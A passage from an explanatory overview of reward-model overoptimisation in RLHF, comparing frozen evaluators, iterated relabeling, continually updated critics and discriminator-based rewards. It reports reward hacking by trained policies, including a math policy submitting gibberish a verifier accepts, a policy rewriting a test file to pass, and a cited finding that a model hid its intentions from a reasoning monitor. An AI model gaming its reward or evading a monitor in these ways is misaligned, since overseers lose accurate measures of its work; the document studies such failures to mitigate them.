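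In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the most recent work in this line, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much additional labels help, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to this quantity, 500 times as many labels would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward models, the data could not distinguish this formula from a plain logarithm, but they clearly ruled out growth in proportion to the number of labels or to its square root. The experiments used a gold model and selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule with human labels and a policy that trains.

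### Frozen evaluators in video and mathematics

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) froze a reward model trained on preferences between videos, then trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters against it. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a benchmark's measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and its measure of image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. The generator had drifted towards producing nearly still videos. One measure, the consistency of the subject from frame to frame, improved because a subject that doesn't move is easy to keep consistent.

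By step 500, the reward model gave generated videos an average score of 0.753 and real ones 0.554. Its scores for the real videos had hardly changed since the start, so a developer who checked it only on real videos would have found nothing wrong.

In a second run against a frozen reward model, the motion measure held up but image quality dropped to 60.01 by step 500, so the form of the damage is evidently hard to predict. Exploitation is also unusually easy in this setting, because the reward model shares part of its network with the generator and scores a compressed, noisy version of the video, where tiny adjustments can change the score. A text policy has to change whole tokens, so it may take much longer to go wrong.

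The researchers' remedy, CoRe, refits the scoring part of the reward model to the generator's latest videos before every generator update, using real videos of high and low quality as reference points. It raised the motion measure to 86.72 and the average of six quality measures from 81.38 to 84.05, though image quality ended lower than it began, at 64.40. Refitting alone wasn't enough, because in a simpler version without the terms that tie the generator to matching real videos, motion rose to 89.67 at first and then collapsed to 19.44.

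Mathematics is a stricter test because the correct answers are known. Programs that check mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong one, but they reject some correct ones written in an unfamiliar form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore had a small language model recheck rejected answers, then fine-tuned this verifier for the task. On a fixed set of examples, fine-tuning raised the share of the verifier's acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%.

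The researchers next trained a policy with the fine-tuned verifier, which was more accurate than the original. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply, but the policy's answers got worse according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent judge. The policy had learned to submit a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Even at its best checkpoint, the policy averaged 55.6 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 for training with the checking program alone and 57.3 for training with the checking program and the original verifier.

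The fixed examples came from ordinary models trying to solve problems, which don't answer with a brace. A later test with deliberately misleading answers did expose the weakness. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35% of answers that opened with a phrase designed to sway it, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning.

The original verifier was therefore vulnerable too, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find its weak points. If so, a frozen evaluator that works in one training run may fail with a stronger policy. They also tested a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. This verifier was also frozen, but its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. So an evaluator's design can matter as much as whether it keeps learning.

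### Why developers freeze reward models anyway

Labels are expensive, and reinforcement learning produces answers very quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total, which is more than people could realistically judge. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that even one accurate reward model would need an impractical amount of feedback. Once developers have paid for a set of labels, they can use a frozen reward model to score millions more answers, paying only for computation.

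Freezing also keeps the training target fixed. If the reward model changes during a run, an answer that earned two points earlier may earn one later, and the critic's estimates will be out of date. The policy and reward model can also make each other worse, as happened in the failed version of CoRe.

A fixed evaluator also makes experiments easier to repeat. Two teams that use the same reward model can compare their policies on one scale, and when a score drops, they know the policy changed, not the evaluator. This helps them find bugs, but it doesn't make the score correct.

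### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Aouad and colleagues describe a limit on KL divergence as the consensus recipe, and in their theory the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who went from 600 comparisons to 300,000 could therefore roughly double the limit.

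Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the KL penalty earned a higher score from the small reward model than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The video experiments used a different restraint, an extra training term that kept the generator close to real footage. Without this term, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by the hundredth. Adding it stretched the decline over hundreds of steps, but in one run the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. Su and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed reward leads to either rapid exploitation or little real optimisation.

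Early stopping is simpler. The developer ends training before the true reward falls too far, or goes back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer can't tell when to stop from the frozen model's score, which keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so someone has to collect fresh judgements during training. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. A company could use human judges instead, at far less cost than labelling every answer. In the worked example above, stopping at d = 5 would give a gain of 2.5. Going further safely would require a better reward model, such as one retrained on new labels, as in iterated RLHF.

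Developers can use ensembles to try to catch a reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. They train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract points when the models disagree. If four models give an answer two points and a fifth gives it minus one, the policy receives minus one, so training is unlikely to reinforce that answer. This works when the models make different mistakes. If all five have learned from the same labels that longer is better, they will all overrate a needlessly long answer. Aouad and colleagues report that ensembles and other cautious scoring methods can reduce overoptimisation. The title of one study they cite, by Jacob Eisenstein and others, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

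### The move to verifiable rewards

Another response is to avoid learned evaluators wherever a program can check the result. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek explains that it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to exploitation during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also decided against retraining them, which would take substantial computing power and complicate the whole process.

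R1-Zero's reward instead came from rules that checked whether its final answers in mathematics were correct, whether its code passed test cases and whether it used the required format. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that verifiable rewards can support a long optimisation run without a learned reward model. However, the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the reward did not discourage either problem.

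To turn R1-Zero's approach into a usable assistant, DeepSeek brought back learned reward models for general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than from people. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them. This is a form of early stopping. DeepSeek also applied a very small KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, which it replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. Such a penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't keep it close to where training began.

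Verifiable rewards also miss some errors. Wang and colleagues note that a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess followed by invented reasoning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tool-use tasks and found that R1-Zero exploited flaws in the scoring in 12–16% of cases, compared with 0.4–0.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was then trained mainly on examples. The two models' training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards.

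Learned preferences remain the usual source of reward for requests that no program can check, such as a letter of condolence. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues still presented a fixed reward model with a KL penalty as standard RLHF. In September, Su and colleagues described training a reward model and then optimising against it as the common method. These descriptions are weaker evidence than a count of what companies do, and companies often keep the details of their training private. Frozen preference models are clearly still in regular use in 2026, but it is hard to say what share of new systems depends on them, or for how much of their training.

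## Does regular relabeling limit the drift?

A frozen reward model has no labels for the new kinds of answer that a policy learns to write, and relabeling supplies them. In experiments, relabeling has let policies move much further from their starting point before the true reward collapses, but it has not yet produced a reward model that policies can't exploit at all.

### What "online" can mean

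Researchers often call such methods "online", but the word can mean that the policy keeps generating new answers during training, that people or another source of ground truth keep judging those answers, or that the evaluator keeps updating on those judgments. Standard RLHF is online only in the first sense, since the labels and the reward model stay fixed throughout.

| Arrangement | Fresh answers from the policy | Fresh human labels | Fresh evaluator parameters |
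|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against a frozen reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Human spot checks to decide when to stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining on more labels for the starting model's answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining on new answers that another model labels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iterated RLHF with human judges | Yes | Yes | Yes, between rounds |

Only the last row resembles the child's repeated tasting at the bakery. Spot checks can reveal an error but don't correct the reward model. Extra labels on old answers miss the errors that the current policy exploits, and labels from another model may contain their own errors.

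Published work uses "online" in more than one of these ways. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines an online method as one that can request new preferences during training. Because updating a language model is expensive, the paper's method requests them in large batches, and the paper uses the name "iterative RLHF" only for this batched version. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe an online recipe for open-source developers, who can rarely afford human feedback during training. The recipe replaces human judges with a preference model built beforehand from public datasets. The labels are new, but they come from a learned evaluator, which a policy may also learn to exploit.

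### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

The main theoretical argument for relabeling predates RLHF and comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings show little else. The program copies him well there, making a mistake with a small probability ε at each step. But one mistake can take it to the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow and may make a mistake at every remaining step.

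Over T steps there are T chances to make that first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the resulting limit on how much worse than the expert the program can do, if each step costs at most 1:

extra cost ≤ T²ε

They also prove a different limit for a program whose error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches by itself:

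extra cost ≤ uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With 100 steps, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the first limit is 10 and the second is 0.2. Doubling the journey to 200 steps raises them to 40 and 0.4. The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the second limit then also grows with the square of the journey's length.

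Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is designed to keep the program's error rate low in the situations it reaches itself. The program first trains on the expert's recordings. Then it drives, and the expert marks what he would have done at each point it reached, including the edge of the road. The program trains on the old and new examples together and drives again.

The guarantee has several conditions. The expert must be able to give the right action wherever the program ends up. Some policy of the kind being trained must fit all the accumulated examples well. The learning method must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the theorem guarantees only that one of the policies produced along the way is good, which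 may not be the last one.

In a kart-racing game, a program trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Programs trained only on its play often got stuck against obstacles because they had no examples of getting free. Having the expert label the programs' own play supplied those examples.

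DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5% on a handwriting task in which the program read each word letter by letter. The program relied only a little on its earlier guesses to identify the next letter. Relabeling probably helps most when a system's behaviour strongly affects what it encounters next, as it does when a policy trains against a reward model.

However, the theorem doesn't cover reward models. Large neural networks don't satisfy the usual conditions for a no-regret guarantee, and people who compare two answers don't supply the best one. The car also runs into unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas policy training favours answers the reward model overrates. DAgger is therefore a reason to expect relabeling to help, but it can't be used to predict how many rounds a reward model will need.

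### RLHF began with relabeling

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues kept updating the reward model they used to train simulated robots and Atari players. The policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards while contractors compared pairs of clips of its behaviour and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers requested labels less often as training went on, halving the rate each time the total amount of training doubled.

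They also trained reward models on the same number of labels, all gathered at the beginning, with 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. In these tests, a program generated the labels from the true reward. The early labels gave poor results. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained player seldom scores, so the early clips presumably contained little evidence that scoring was good.

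Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns. Their comparison isolates the effect of label timing well, but it is a harsh test of freezing the reward model, because the first clips came from policies that acted at random. For a chatbot, people first label answers from a model that already writes sensibly, which gives a frozen reward model a much better start.

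The following year, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the same arrangement in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In their fullest schedule, they collected 500 labels before training and another 6,300 spread throughout it, and the reward model continued to train on the old labels along with the new ones.

Updates became less frequent with language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, and reported that this efficiently improved both the data and the models. Wolf and colleagues explain that the updates were meant to fix reward models that were unreliable among high-scoring answers, a problem attributed to a shortage of labelled examples with such scores. A policy already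 trained against a reward model produces many high-scoring answers, so labelling its output supplies the missing examples.

Weekly updates also increase the total number of labels, so if the reward model improves from week to week, the cause could be either that the labels are fresher or that there are more of them.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues' experiments make it possible to compare these explanations. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. The researchers ran four rounds with 1,000 new comparisons each, and used eight random seeds for every design except one, which had four.

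The weight of the KL penalty, β, was only 0.0001, so a policy at a KL divergence of 200 would lose an average of 0.02 points. The penalty therefore did very little to limit the policy's drift.

In the first round, the true reward fell sharply once the divergence passed about 200, and turned negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the instruction-following model kept a positive true reward even at high divergences, regardless of which labels the reward model was trained on. Most designs improved little after the third round, and the reward models still scored the policy's answers slightly too high after the fourth round.

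| Design choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | All rounds; an equal-sized sample across rounds; latest round only | All prevented the collapse; using all rounds worked best |
| Reward that the policy optimises | Latest model; average of all models' scores; lowest score; one model with averaged parameters | The averaging methods gained little with 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved substantially with 160 million |
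| Policy at the start of a round | Instruction-following model; previous policy; a blend | Restarting from the instruction-following model was the most reliable |

The runs that used only the latest labels show the effect of freshness most clearly. In the fourth round, their reward models trained on no more labels than in the first, yet the true reward no longer collapsed, so fresh labels must have helped for reasons other than quantity. This design had only four seeds, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the others. Using the labels from all four rounds worked even better, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Both freshness and quantity seem to matter, and keeping the old labels also keeps examples of earlier mistakes in the reward model's training data.

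A better reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already overoptimised an earlier one. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted each round improved every time, even though their reward models were trained on labels sampled across rounds in the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers during prolonged training. A policy that nearly always writes the same answer leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward and a judge little to compare.

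The blended policies started each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. They improved steadily on average, but blending couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimised most severely. Restarting avoids this problem by discarding everything the policy has learned, useful or not, and carrying over only the labels and reward models. An animal can't restart, so the child has to lose a bad habit while keeping the brain that learned it.

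These policies and reward models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model gave consistent labels on demand. Human judges disagree, get tired, and might overlook an exploit that a gold model detects. The experiment is good evidence that relabeling helps when the ground truth is reliable, but less useful for predicting how many rounds of relabeling a company would need.

### Retraining on known exploits

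Developers may also notice particular faults in a policy's answers and add examples of those faults to the reward model's training data. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to reply as a clinical counsellor. Its reward model had learned from preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. They estimated the replies' true quality with a benchmark in which one language model plays 50 patients and another rates each conversation from 1 to 6.

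Training against the frozen reward model raised its scores throughout, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, after 200 steps. By then about 60% of the replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Similarly, in a separate experiment with short stories, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

The researchers then built about 15,000 corrective pairs from replies written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the 20 faults listed by a language model, and the rejected reply to the same prompt had at least one. They added these pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 examples, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing.

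The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the original, so this test did not reveal the failure. Fixed examples also failed to reveal the weakness in Huang and colleagues' mathematics verifier.

Baldo and colleagues describe the new faults as mostly different from the old ones, but the two published lists overlap more than this suggests. Both contain a fault called "Stacked multi-part questions", and both criticise replies that repeat the patient's words at length before asking anything. Other faults are clearly different. The original policy tended to pad its replies, whereas the new list includes very short ones, such as "Night.", that ignore what the patient has shared. The retraining may therefore have left some old weaknesses in place as well as exposing new ones.

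This doesn't show that human relabeling would have failed too. The answers and the reward model's parameters were fresh, but no psychologist compared the new pairs. A language model decided which answers had faults, and an answer could count as preferred only if the original reward model had scored it in the top quarter. The corrective data could therefore reproduce any error in the original scores or any that the language model shared. The experiment also had only one round of retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvement continue into the third round.

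The researchers had a different remedy in mind, which they call Dynalize. It leaves the reward model frozen and changes the reward around it:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for faults that the high-scoring answers share, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the active penalties. For example, an answer that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties receives 0.4. The system drops a penalty when no answer in a step triggers it, and can restore it if the fault returns.

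With the original reward model, the penalties raised the final counselling score from 3.37 to 3.80. In creative writing, the final score on a 100-point benchmark rose from 54.8 to 60.5. Even with the penalties, the counselling score fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80, so some overoptimisation probably remained. At the end of training, counselling replies had more than four of the listed faults on average without penalties, and fewer than two under Dynalize.

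The model that wrote the penalties also rated the benchmark conversations, so it might have favoured replies without the faults it had identified. Two other models rated the same conversations and found similar or larger advantages, which reduces this concern but doesn't replace a psychologist's opinion. The main counselling comparison used one training run per method.

Penalties can respond to a fault only once it is visible. Replies that began with "Okay" spread just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty targeted them. Penalties are still faster than periodic retraining because they can change the reward within a few steps of a fault's appearance, before training reinforces the fault for the rest of a round.

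### Which errors a new round can reach

New labels correct the reward model mainly on answers like those the latest policy writes. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the new labels also let the reward model guide a policy safely over a wider range. But in every round, the full distributions of the small and gold models' scores diverged again once the policy had moved past the kind of answer in the labelled data. They diverged fastest in the first round, so relabeling slowed the drift as well as delaying it.

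Relabeling would be complete if developers could train a policy against a reward model, relabel the policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those labels, and get the same reward model back. Such a reward model is "performatively stable", a term from performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change what they predict. Repeated retraining reliably reaches a stable model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers.

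Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this last condition. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two answers, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.9. A fully optimised policy with a KL penalty of weight β favours the first by a factor of exp(0.1/β). With β at 0.1, the policy favours the first answer by 2.7 to 1, and if relabeling swaps the scores, it favours the second by the same ratio. With β at 0.0001, as in their experiments, the policy would abandon one answer almost completely for the other. The new labels would then describe answers that the next policy hardly ever writes. A larger KL penalty should make the rounds steadier, though it also limits how much the policy can improve in each round.

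Relabeling helps much less with answers that the reward model underrates, because the policy seldom writes them for people to judge. Ibarz and colleagues had the same problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires a lot of exploration. Agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress, even though people kept providing labels throughout training, because they could judge only the clips the agents produced. Demonstrations by an expert player helped a lot. Similarly, for a chatbot, a person could write an answer of the underrated kind and include it in a comparison.

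The length of a round also matters. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, the true reward collapsed within the 6,000 steps before the next relabeling. They recommend early stopping for developers who want to carry a policy forward, because new labels can correct the reward model's scores without restoring the variety the policy has already lost.

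## Can the evaluator be updated while the policy learns?

In iterated RLHF, a policy may exploit a mistake in the reward model for thousands of steps before the next round of labels corrects it. Some newer systems shorten this delay by updating the evaluator during the training run, sometimes at every step. The clearest comparison so far suggests this keeps the evaluator accurate, at least on tasks where a program can check the answers.

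People can't label answers that quickly, so the correction has to come from somewhere else. Designers have used programs that mark answers, examples collected in advance, and the policy's own outputs. (The evolving penalties of Baldo and colleagues don't count here, because they leave the evaluator itself frozen.)

### Using a program's marks twice

DeepSeek decided against retraining reward models for R1-Zero, partly because of the computing power it would take. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PRIME that retrains a reward model at every step. When a policy trains on mathematics or coding problems, a program already has to mark its answers to reward them. PRIME reuses these marks as labels to correct the reward model, so labelling takes almost no extra work.

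The evaluator is a process reward model, which scores the steps within an answer. Suppose a 500-token solution goes wrong in its third line. The program checks only the final answer, so every line gets the same penalty, whereas a process reward model could lower the score of the third line alone. Training such a model usually requires people to label each step. Estimating each step's value automatically avoids this labeling but takes about ten times as many generated answers.

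*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had already offered a way round this problem. If the reward model is itself a language model, labels for whole answers are enough to give it a score for every token:

token reward = β · log[ q(token) / q₀(token) ]

Here q is the probability that the reward model gives the token after the preceding text, and q₀ is the probability from a reference model. The token rewards add up to the score for the whole answer, which a standard formula converts into a predicted probability that the answer is correct:

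P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

PRIME sets β at 0.05. If q is 4% higher than q₀ for each of the 500 tokens, the score is 0.98 and the predicted probability of acceptance is 73%. If the program then rejects the answer, the prediction error is −0.73 and training lowers the score. If the program accepts it, the error is +0.27 and training raises the score. Nobody labels the individual steps, but a step that appears mostly in rejected answers tends to lose reward.

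The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one language model. At first q equals q₀, so every token's reward is zero. Each round of training then has five stages:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and the program marks them.
2. The algorithm discards questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy. If all four answers are right, for example, their marks give no reason to prefer one over another.
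3. The reward model scores every token in the remaining answers, then trains on the program's marks.
4. The algorithm compares each answer's mark with the average for the other answers to that question, does the same for the token rewards, and adds the results.
5. The policy becomes more likely to write whatever came out above average.

If two of the four answers are right, the mark contributes 1 − 1/3, or +0.67, for each right answer and −0.67 for each wrong one. The token rewards then spread credit and blame unevenly within each answer.

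To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues first trained a reward model on 500,000 extra examples written by other language models. They froze it in one run and kept updating it in another. They measured each version's accuracy by pairing right and wrong answers and checking which scored higher. The frozen model started out accurate but got worse over roughly 200 steps, while the updated one improved. The policy trained with the updated model also did better.

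A reward model that had no such preparation and learned only from the policy's own answers produced the best policy. By step 240 it had trained on at most about 246,000 labeled answers, roughly half as many as the other model had before the run began. Labels on the policy's own answers apparently helped more than a larger number of labels on other models' answers. The researchers suspect that starting the policy and the reward model from the same network also helped.

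After 240 steps, the policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for one trained on the program's marks alone. Both had started at 28.8. PRIME also raised the average by 1.7 to 3.6 points when used with three other reinforcement-learning algorithms. None of the experiments used a KL penalty.

However, the program's marks remained part of the policy's reward throughout, so a policy that learned to fool the reward model would still have lost points for wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that updates keep an evaluator accurate, but it can't show that an updated evaluator would be safe to optimise against without the program's marks.

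The marks also correct only an answer's total score. If the sentence "Let me check this carefully" happens to appear mostly in right answers, it could earn a reward even when the policy checks nothing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that adding up imperfect step rewards also adds up their errors, and that a policy can exploit steps whose scores are too high.

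### From mathematics to condolence letters

Programs can't check the results of some requests, such as whether a letter of condolence is kind. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to extend the benefits of checkable tasks to these requests when it trained Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that first learned to judge answers from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each open-ended request, then compared them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria described how the assistant should behave in general, some targeted known ways of exploiting the reward, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. The company calls the model in this role a critic, although it compares finished answers, whereas PPO's critic predicts future reward.

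Meanwhile, the policy was answering questions that a program could check, and the results continuously updated the critic. Moonshot AI's idea is that this feedback also improves the critic's judgement on tasks without a checkable answer. Kimi's website gives the example of writing a research report.

Some of this learning could plausibly transfer to other tasks. A critic that gets better at spotting a faulty step in a proof may also get better at noticing a contradiction in a research report. But if the critic overrates flowery condolence letters, no algebra problem will produce a prediction error about them, just as the child's visits to the bakery won't correct what she expects at the dentist. Correction for these letters comes mainly from the original preference data and the written criteria, which aren't updated in response to what the policy writes.

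In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open-source models on the LMSYS Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking was based on more than 3,000 votes. Kimi K2 also won 85% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, more than any of the six rivals listed. The finished models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these results how much the critic's updates contributed.

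### Learning to tell the policy from a person

Human examples can correct an evaluator even when nobody is available to judge new answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an output came from a person or from the policy. Their method, VARL, combines this estimate with a check on the task itself:

reward = pass × D

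Pass is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced the output. The discriminator keeps training on the human examples and the policy's latest outputs, so a trick becomes easier to detect as the policy uses it more.

An ideal discriminator would set D at h / (h + p), where h is the share of human outputs of a given kind and p is the share of the policy's. In the researchers' story-writing experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of those from a policy trained without a discriminator. Suppose stories varied only in tone, and half of a policy's stories were ominous. D would be 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, for an ominous story and 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64, for any other. Dropping the ominous tone would nearly quadruple the reward. Once only 10% of the policy's stories were ominous,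 D would be 0.5 for both kinds, and the policy would gain nothing by changing further.

The researchers tried VARL on three tasks. In bug fixing, the examples were 22,000 human repairs of faulty programs. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. A policy trained only to pass the tests was similarly accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction not to.

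In story writing, VARL raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better, but its stories were much less varied. The "check" in this task was another language model's preference, so the discriminator was combined with a second learned evaluator rather than with ground truth. A different, stronger model judged the final stories, which reduces the risk that the win rate reflects only one model's preferences.

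The third task tested cheating more directly. The policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution together with an unchanged test file, but the training reward came from running whatever test file it returned. A policy trained on this reward alone soon learned to rewrite the test. With a KL penalty added, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tried. A cheating output can reuse most of the words and patterns of an honest one, so it may incur only a small penalty.

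With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy increased from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the discriminator learned to recognise the cheating once it became common. The timing fits, but their main comparisons don't include a frozen discriminator, so they can't show how much the updates contributed.

The examples for this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and the researchers deliberately left cheating in 10% of them. The policy cheated less often than that, which the idea that VARL matches its examples doesn't fully explain.

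Multiplying the two parts of the reward also matters. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and have a D of 0.5, while cheating attempts always pass but have a D of 0.05. Adding the parts gives honest attempts an average reward of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and cheating attempts 1.05. Multiplying them gives honest attempts 0.1 and cheating attempts 0.05. In the experiments, the choice between adding and multiplying made a large difference on the arithmetic task but little in bug fixing.

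A discriminator can also learn the wrong distinction. When the researchers gave it complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as training continued. Training was steadier when they gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. Even a good discriminator measures only how closely an output resembles the examples. The discriminator alone didn't improve bug-fixing accuracy, and it could penalise a policy for finding a better style than people use.

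*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses real videos in much the same way. It alternates between training a video generator and training the networks that judge how natural the generator's motion looks. One of these networks started from a classical rule of thumb that a moving point keeps the same brightness from frame to frame. Directly rewarding the generator for following this rule led to blurry, static videos. Real footage breaks the rule because of changing light and camera noise, so the network instead learns how the departures in real videos differ from those in generated ones. The generator also trains on real videos, much as in CoRe.

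Both methods compare the reference examples with the policy's recent outputs. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that instead updates the reward to separate an expert's behaviour from that of all past versions of the policy. This resembles the way DAgger keeps old examples, and it should make it harder for a policy to return to a trick it abandoned several rounds earlier.

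### When the evaluator and the policy agree with each other

Some methods go further and treat training as a contest between the reward model and the policy. Wang and colleagues give the example of APO, in which the two take turns. The policy changes its answers to raise its score, then the reward model adapts to those answers to remove the policy's advantage. Because the policy's answers serve as new training data, the reward model doesn't need fresh human labels at every step.

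The policy's outputs show which kinds of answers score highly, but not whether those scores are deserved. Suppose a policy raises its scores by writing more clearly and by adding a confident closing paragraph to every answer. A reward model that marked down whatever had become common would penalize both changes. To penalize only the closing paragraph, it must keep fitting some human judgements while it adapts.

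Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy may settle on the same shortcut instead of competing, if they adapt closely to each other and nothing outside grounds them. For example, the evaluator might reward confident closing paragraphs, the policy might write them every time, and the evaluator might then learn in its next round of training that they are typical of good answers. No prediction error would remain to reveal the mistake.

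Byrnes's proposed circuit has the same weakness in "defer-to-predictor" mode, where the predictor's own output serves as its training signal until an override supplies a different one. A training loop needs an equivalent override.

The evidence for the warning is still limited. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues cite two studies for the claim that repeated adaptation often produces shared blind spots. In the first, by Wolf and colleagues, gold labels kept the loop grounded. The second, by Bowen Baker and others, found that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating, but as the survey describes it, the monitor didn't learn from the policy.

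URPO, a method that combines policy training and reward modelling in a single process, provides more direct evidence. The survey reports that rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and that human preference data was still necessary.

### Correction after release

All these methods make their corrections during training, but a company with a popular product could also learn from how people use it afterwards. For example, the maker of a coding assistant could record whether users keep, change or delete its suggested edits. Each week, the company could retrain an evaluator on these records and use that evaluator to train the assistant. The records would cover the assistant's current output and keep arriving for as long as people used the product.

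Users' decisions to keep or delete edits would be less reliable than a good set of tests. A hurried user may keep an edit that contains a bug, or delete a good one because the plan has changed. A persuasive explanation from the assistant may also lead someone to keep a bad edit. And if the company reported that its users were keeping more edits, independent measurements of the code's quality would be useful, because the company has a commercial interest in that result.

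The table rates each arrangement on three questions.

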